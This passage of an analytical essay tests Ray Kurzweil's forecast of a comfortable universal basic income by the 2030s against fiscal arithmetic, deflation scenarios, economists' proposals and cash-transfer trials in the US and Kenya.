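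This method exaggerates the surplus, because people who lost Facebook would do something else with the time and lose only the difference in value. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured that difference more directly in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They asked people how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a month, and held some of them to their answers. The median answer in 2016 was about $48. Multiplied by Kurzweil's number of users, that comes to about $107 billion a year, a little over a third of his estimate. The true total could be higher, since some people would want far more than the median.

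Even $1 trillion would not fill the gap, because US output in 2016 would have been about 17% higher, or more than $3 trillion, if productivity had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people also got unmeasured benefits from earlier inventions. Hidden value therefore explains the slowdown only if it has grown much faster than it used to.

Nordhaus did a similar calculation for the information technology that consumers pay for, about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 points (his draft says 0.025, apparently a slip), compared with the slowdown of 1.5 points.

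Kurzweil is right that people get a great deal from free products, and GDP understates how much better off they are. But free products don't lower the price of what the other $70 of the household budget buys, so a family can get hundreds of dollars' worth of free services and still be unable to afford its rent.

### Why phones became more expensive in 2026

In 2026, AI made one of Kurzweil's favourite examples, the smartphone, more expensive. Data centres were buying so many memory chips that phone makers ran short of them.

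The shortage may end once manufacturers build more factories, and a few bad years would hardly show on Kurzweil's chart of computing since 1939. But people have to buy phones at current prices, and when AI makes chips more valuable, data centres can outbid phone makers for them.

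## Will a universal basic income arrive in the 2030s?

If AI pushes wages down while rents stay high, people will need income from something other than a job. At the TED conference in April 2018, Kurzweil predicted that the developed world would have a universal basic income in the early 2030s, and the whole world by the end of that decade. "You'll be able to live very well on that," he said, according to Business Insider. He had already supported the idea in 2016.

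His later forecasts are weaker. In the 2024 book, according to Shortform, he expects AI's wealth to lead rich countries to adopt some form of UBI or to provide necessities directly. Free housing, food and clinics would fulfil that forecast even if nobody received any cash, so he is predicting a wider safety net rather than a universal payment. In la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), he said only that UBI "could provide a safety net" in the decade starting in the 2030s. The 2018 forecast is the one worth testing, because in it he specified who would be paid, how well they would live and by when.

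### Can falling prices pay for it?

Asked at TED how countries with large deficits would pay for a universal basic income, Kurzweil predicted that massive deflation would make goods much cheaper, Axios reported.

Paying every adult in the United States $1,000 a month would cost $3.1 trillion a year, or about 10% of GDP, based on the 2020 count of 258 million adults. That is about 60% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures overstate the burden on taxpayers, because they would receive the payments too, and someone who paid $12,000 more in tax each year would get it all back. But the government would still have to collect the money, and higher tax rates can discourage work and investment.

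An income of $12,000 a year is not enough to live very well at today's prices. It is below the official poverty guideline for a single person, which was $15,650 in 2025. If living very well now costs $60,000 a year, prices would have to fall by 80%, or about 20% a year from 2026 to 2033, for $12,000 to be enough.

Such a fall would also affect federal revenue. The table assumes that this revenue stays the same share of GDP and that the government does not borrow more.

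| | Today | Prices halve, output unchanged | Prices halve, output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of paying each adult what $1,000 a month buys today | $3.1 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.55 trillion |
| Federal revenue | $5.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| Payments as a share of revenue | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Federal debt as a share of GDP | 101% | 202% | 101% |

Deflation alone doesn't make the payment more affordable, because revenue falls as fast as the cost. It also doubles the debt burden, since the debt stays fixed in dollars. Producing more does make the payment more affordable, and Kurzweil could fairly reply that AI will make goods cheap by producing far more of them, as in the last column. His case then depends on how fast output grows and how much of the gain governments can tax.

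In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) model a future in which AI permanently displaces many workers and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. In their model, GDP is about 9% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, and 35% higher after thirty. The government collects only about 15% of the extra income in tax, because US law taxes capital lightly. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average tax rate of 25.9% on all their income.

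At a 15% tax rate, the extra revenue after ten years would be a little over 1% of GDP, while the payments would cost 10%. AI would have to raise output by about two-thirds to cover them in full. Reaching that level by 2033 would take seven or eight percentage points of extra growth every year. Doubling the tax rate would halve the extra output needed, but a country that did so alone might lose companies to its neighbours.

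*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) is more encouraging. In its model, AI profits could fund a UBI worth 11% of GDP, without new taxes or new jobs, once AI was about five to six times as productive as existing automation. Governments would still have to obtain those profits.

### Value that governments can't tax

If Kurzweil is right that GDP misses trillions of dollars of value in free digital products, the funding problem is worse. FAI objects that if AI's benefits also come as free products, they can't pay for public spending, because governments tax transactions. If a free app replaces an accountant who charges $200, the customer saves $200 and the government loses the tax on the fee.

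The customer also needs less cash, so Kurzweil could argue that a smaller basic income would be enough. That argument holds for advice and entertainment but not for rent. FAI suggests that companies could turn some of the hidden value into taxable revenue by charging each customer what a product is worth to them. People would then need more cash, because the products would no longer be free.

FAI also cites a test that Kling set in 2005. He wrote that economic growth would have outpaced the cost of America's existing benefits if output per person had grown more than fivefold by 2025. Actual growth was far lower.

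### Khosla's version

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, makes a similar argument with more specific numbers. He predicts that by 2040, $10,000 will buy more than $100,000 does today, including housing and health care (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). That would require prices to fall by about 15% a year for fourteen years. Governments could then afford to support everyone through a UBI, a national wealth fund or some other mechanism.

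Khosla is more open than Kurzweil about what could go wrong. He says that $15 trillion of US GDP is labour and that most of it will disappear. Taxes on wages supply most federal revenue, so much of that revenue would disappear too. He would also abolish income tax from 2030 for people earning under $100,000, and make up the loss by taxing capital gains like ordinary income. That might be enough while most people still had jobs, but the capital gains tax would have to raise far more once their wages had gone.

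His timetable is also slower. He expects the years from 2030 to 2040 to be "really chaotic", while Kurzweil expects people to be living well on a basic income during that period.

### Will the owners of AI share?

Kurzweil told Wadhwa in 2012 that the "haves" would have an economic incentive to share the new prosperity "because they will need markets". *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports a similar argument from the futurist Martin Ford, that if jobs no longer give people money to spend, something else must.

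This may be a good reason for a government to pay people, but it gives a single company little reason to do so voluntarily. If a company pays $100 towards a basic income and gets $2 of it back in sales, it has lost $98, plus the cost of making the goods. It would do better to let other companies pay. Even if all companies paid together, their owners would in effect be giving away their products. The owners could instead produce for one another and build more data centres, houses and yachts.

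Wadhwa doubted that prosperity would be shared, citing the robber barons, the American industrialists who amassed huge fortunes in the nineteenth century. Kurzweil called this "overly simplistic", since the world economy had grown steadily for two centuries. But growth doesn't determine who gets the money. In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, Kuttner (2026) retells the economist Wassily Leontief's parable about an economy with only one worker left, whose job is to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth, and Kuttner answers that AI's new wealth is already going almost entirely to a few billionaires.

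Fear of voters gives the rich a better reason to share than the need for customers. Khosla warns that people will "revoke capitalism" if it leaves 80% of them behind. Dynan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, telling billionaires that if they oppose a good version of progressive taxation, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This reason holds only while voters can still impose taxes. In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Khosla says money will stop mattering by 2036 only if politics permits the abundance.

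Other AI leaders have endorsed some kind of payment, but few make Kurzweil's unconditional forecast. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Amodei says long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and that he suggests taxing AI companies or capital gains. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own. He prefers to give people a stake in AI, through public wealth funds or a share of computing power.

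### What economists recommend

Daron Acemoglu argued in a 2019 essay, *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea*, that UBI would be ruinously expensive unless governments made deep cuts to other benefits, which would hurt the people who most need help. He preferred to top up low incomes and create good jobs. His more recent work with Autor and Simon Johnson, which Dynan and colleagues cite, shows that the US tax code favours investment in machines over employing people. Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers about 15% cheaper to employ.

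The Italian interviewer asked Kurzweil about Acemoglu's view that whether AI replaces workers or helps them depends on what society decides. Kurzweil repeated that people are not competing with AI. This does not answer Acemoglu's question about what employers will use AI for.

Anton Korinek takes the possibility of a world without enough work more seriously. He and Megan Juelfs argued in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022) that if wages fall far enough, only benefits or widely shared ownership of capital can prevent mass misery. Korinek would set up income support in advance and increase it as labour income shrinks. This seems the most sensible response to uncertainty about Kurzweil's dates, because the payments would stay small if AI created plenty of work, and the government wouldn't have to invent a system during a crisis if it didn't.

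Acemoglu and Korinek disagree mainly about which future to plan for. Dynan and colleagues suggest UBI only for their scenario of major, permanent job loss, alongside public jobs, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of businesses. For milder job losses, they discuss longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

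### What the trials have found

The non-profit OpenResearch ran one of the largest US trials of unconditional cash. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. According to Mureithi, those who got the larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, or eight or nine fewer working days a year. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some of the gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

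In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial across 295 villages. GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for twelve years. Another 80 villages got the same daily amount for two years, 71 got a single payment of about $500 per adult, and 100 got nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients were not working less overall, though some had left wage jobs to run their own businesses. Businesses grew more in the villages with the twelve-year promise than in those with the two-year promise, although both had received the same amount by then.

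That difference is a reason to be cautious about short trials, because people evidently behave differently when they expect the money to last. Few would give up a career for three years of payments, but more might for a lifetime of them.

Paying 1,000 people scattered across two states also can't show how rents and wages would change if everyone received the money. The Kenyan trial gives better evidence on this because it pays whole villages, but its money comes from donors. Neither trial shows how people would respond to the taxes needed to fund a national scheme.

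The recipients in both trials could also find work, whereas Kurzweil's forecast concerns a time when machines can do most jobs. A slight drop in working hours would hardly matter then. Whether people could live on the payment for decades would matter much more, and no trial has tested that. The trials do weaken the common objection that people stop working as soon as they get free money.

### How far governments have gone

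No large developed country had a universal basic income by December 2026. The closest thing to a national scheme is in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that in late 2025 began paying each resident citizen about $200 every three months. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was, like the Marshall Islands payment, too little to live on.

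US policy has recently moved away from UBI. Dynan and colleagues note that Congress passed large tax cuts and large benefit cuts in 2025. They also cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about the best way to provide incomes if machines did almost all paid work, in which 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal monthly payment.

For Kurzweil's first date to hold, most rich countries would have to adopt a permanent payment within about seven years, and AI would have to make that payment enough to live on very well. Governments can act quickly in an emergency. In 2020, the United States sent most adults up to $1,200 within weeks of Congress approving the payments. But it borrowed the money, and the payments were meant to cover only a few months. A sudden, obvious loss of jobs could bring similar payments in the early 2030s. Modest payments to people who lose their jobs are much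 more likely by then than a comfortable income for everyone.

The worldwide forecast is harder still to defend. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its income per person is below roughly $1,100 a year, so paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost more than ten times what such a country earns. Either prices there would have to collapse or rich countries would have to pay, and Kurzweil's argument about customers gives rich countries little reason to pay.

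### Meaning and purpose

At TED, Kurzweil said that once people had a basic income, their main concern would be meaning and purpose. He repeats this in his 2024 book and predicts that in the 2030s people will create "meaningful expressions that we cannot imagine or understand today", as quoted in Nautilus. He responds to the worry about idleness by saying that people will do what they enjoy and call it work.

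In the same survey, 67% of Americans said a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Another 21% said it would be mostly good.

An experiment in a refugee camp, which Dynan and colleagues also describe, supports both sides. Employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, so an income doesn't replace everything a job provides. But two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay, which is close to what Kurzweil predicts. Long-term unemployed Germans report much higher life satisfaction once they retire, while people who retire from a job report little change. The researchers think this is because nobody expects retired people to work. Being jobless might therefore be less distressing if AI made it normal.

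People might also spend their time on things they enjoy but later regret. FAI cites research suggesting that better video games led young men to work less, and imagines AI drawing people away from work in ways that harm their relationships and future wellbeing. Kurzweil expects people to learn and create, but he gives little reason to think that most would choose this over entertainment that AI had made far more absorbing.

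Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, raises a more serious objection in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025). She argues that being paid for a skill makes people more secure because others depend on them. Someone who lives on a basic income depends on the government, which can stop paying if money runs short. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half in 2016 to save money, though Alaskans at least had other incomes. The stake in AI that Altman now favours could be safer than a monthly payment if people owned it outright, because a government would have to confiscate it rather than reduce next year's budget.
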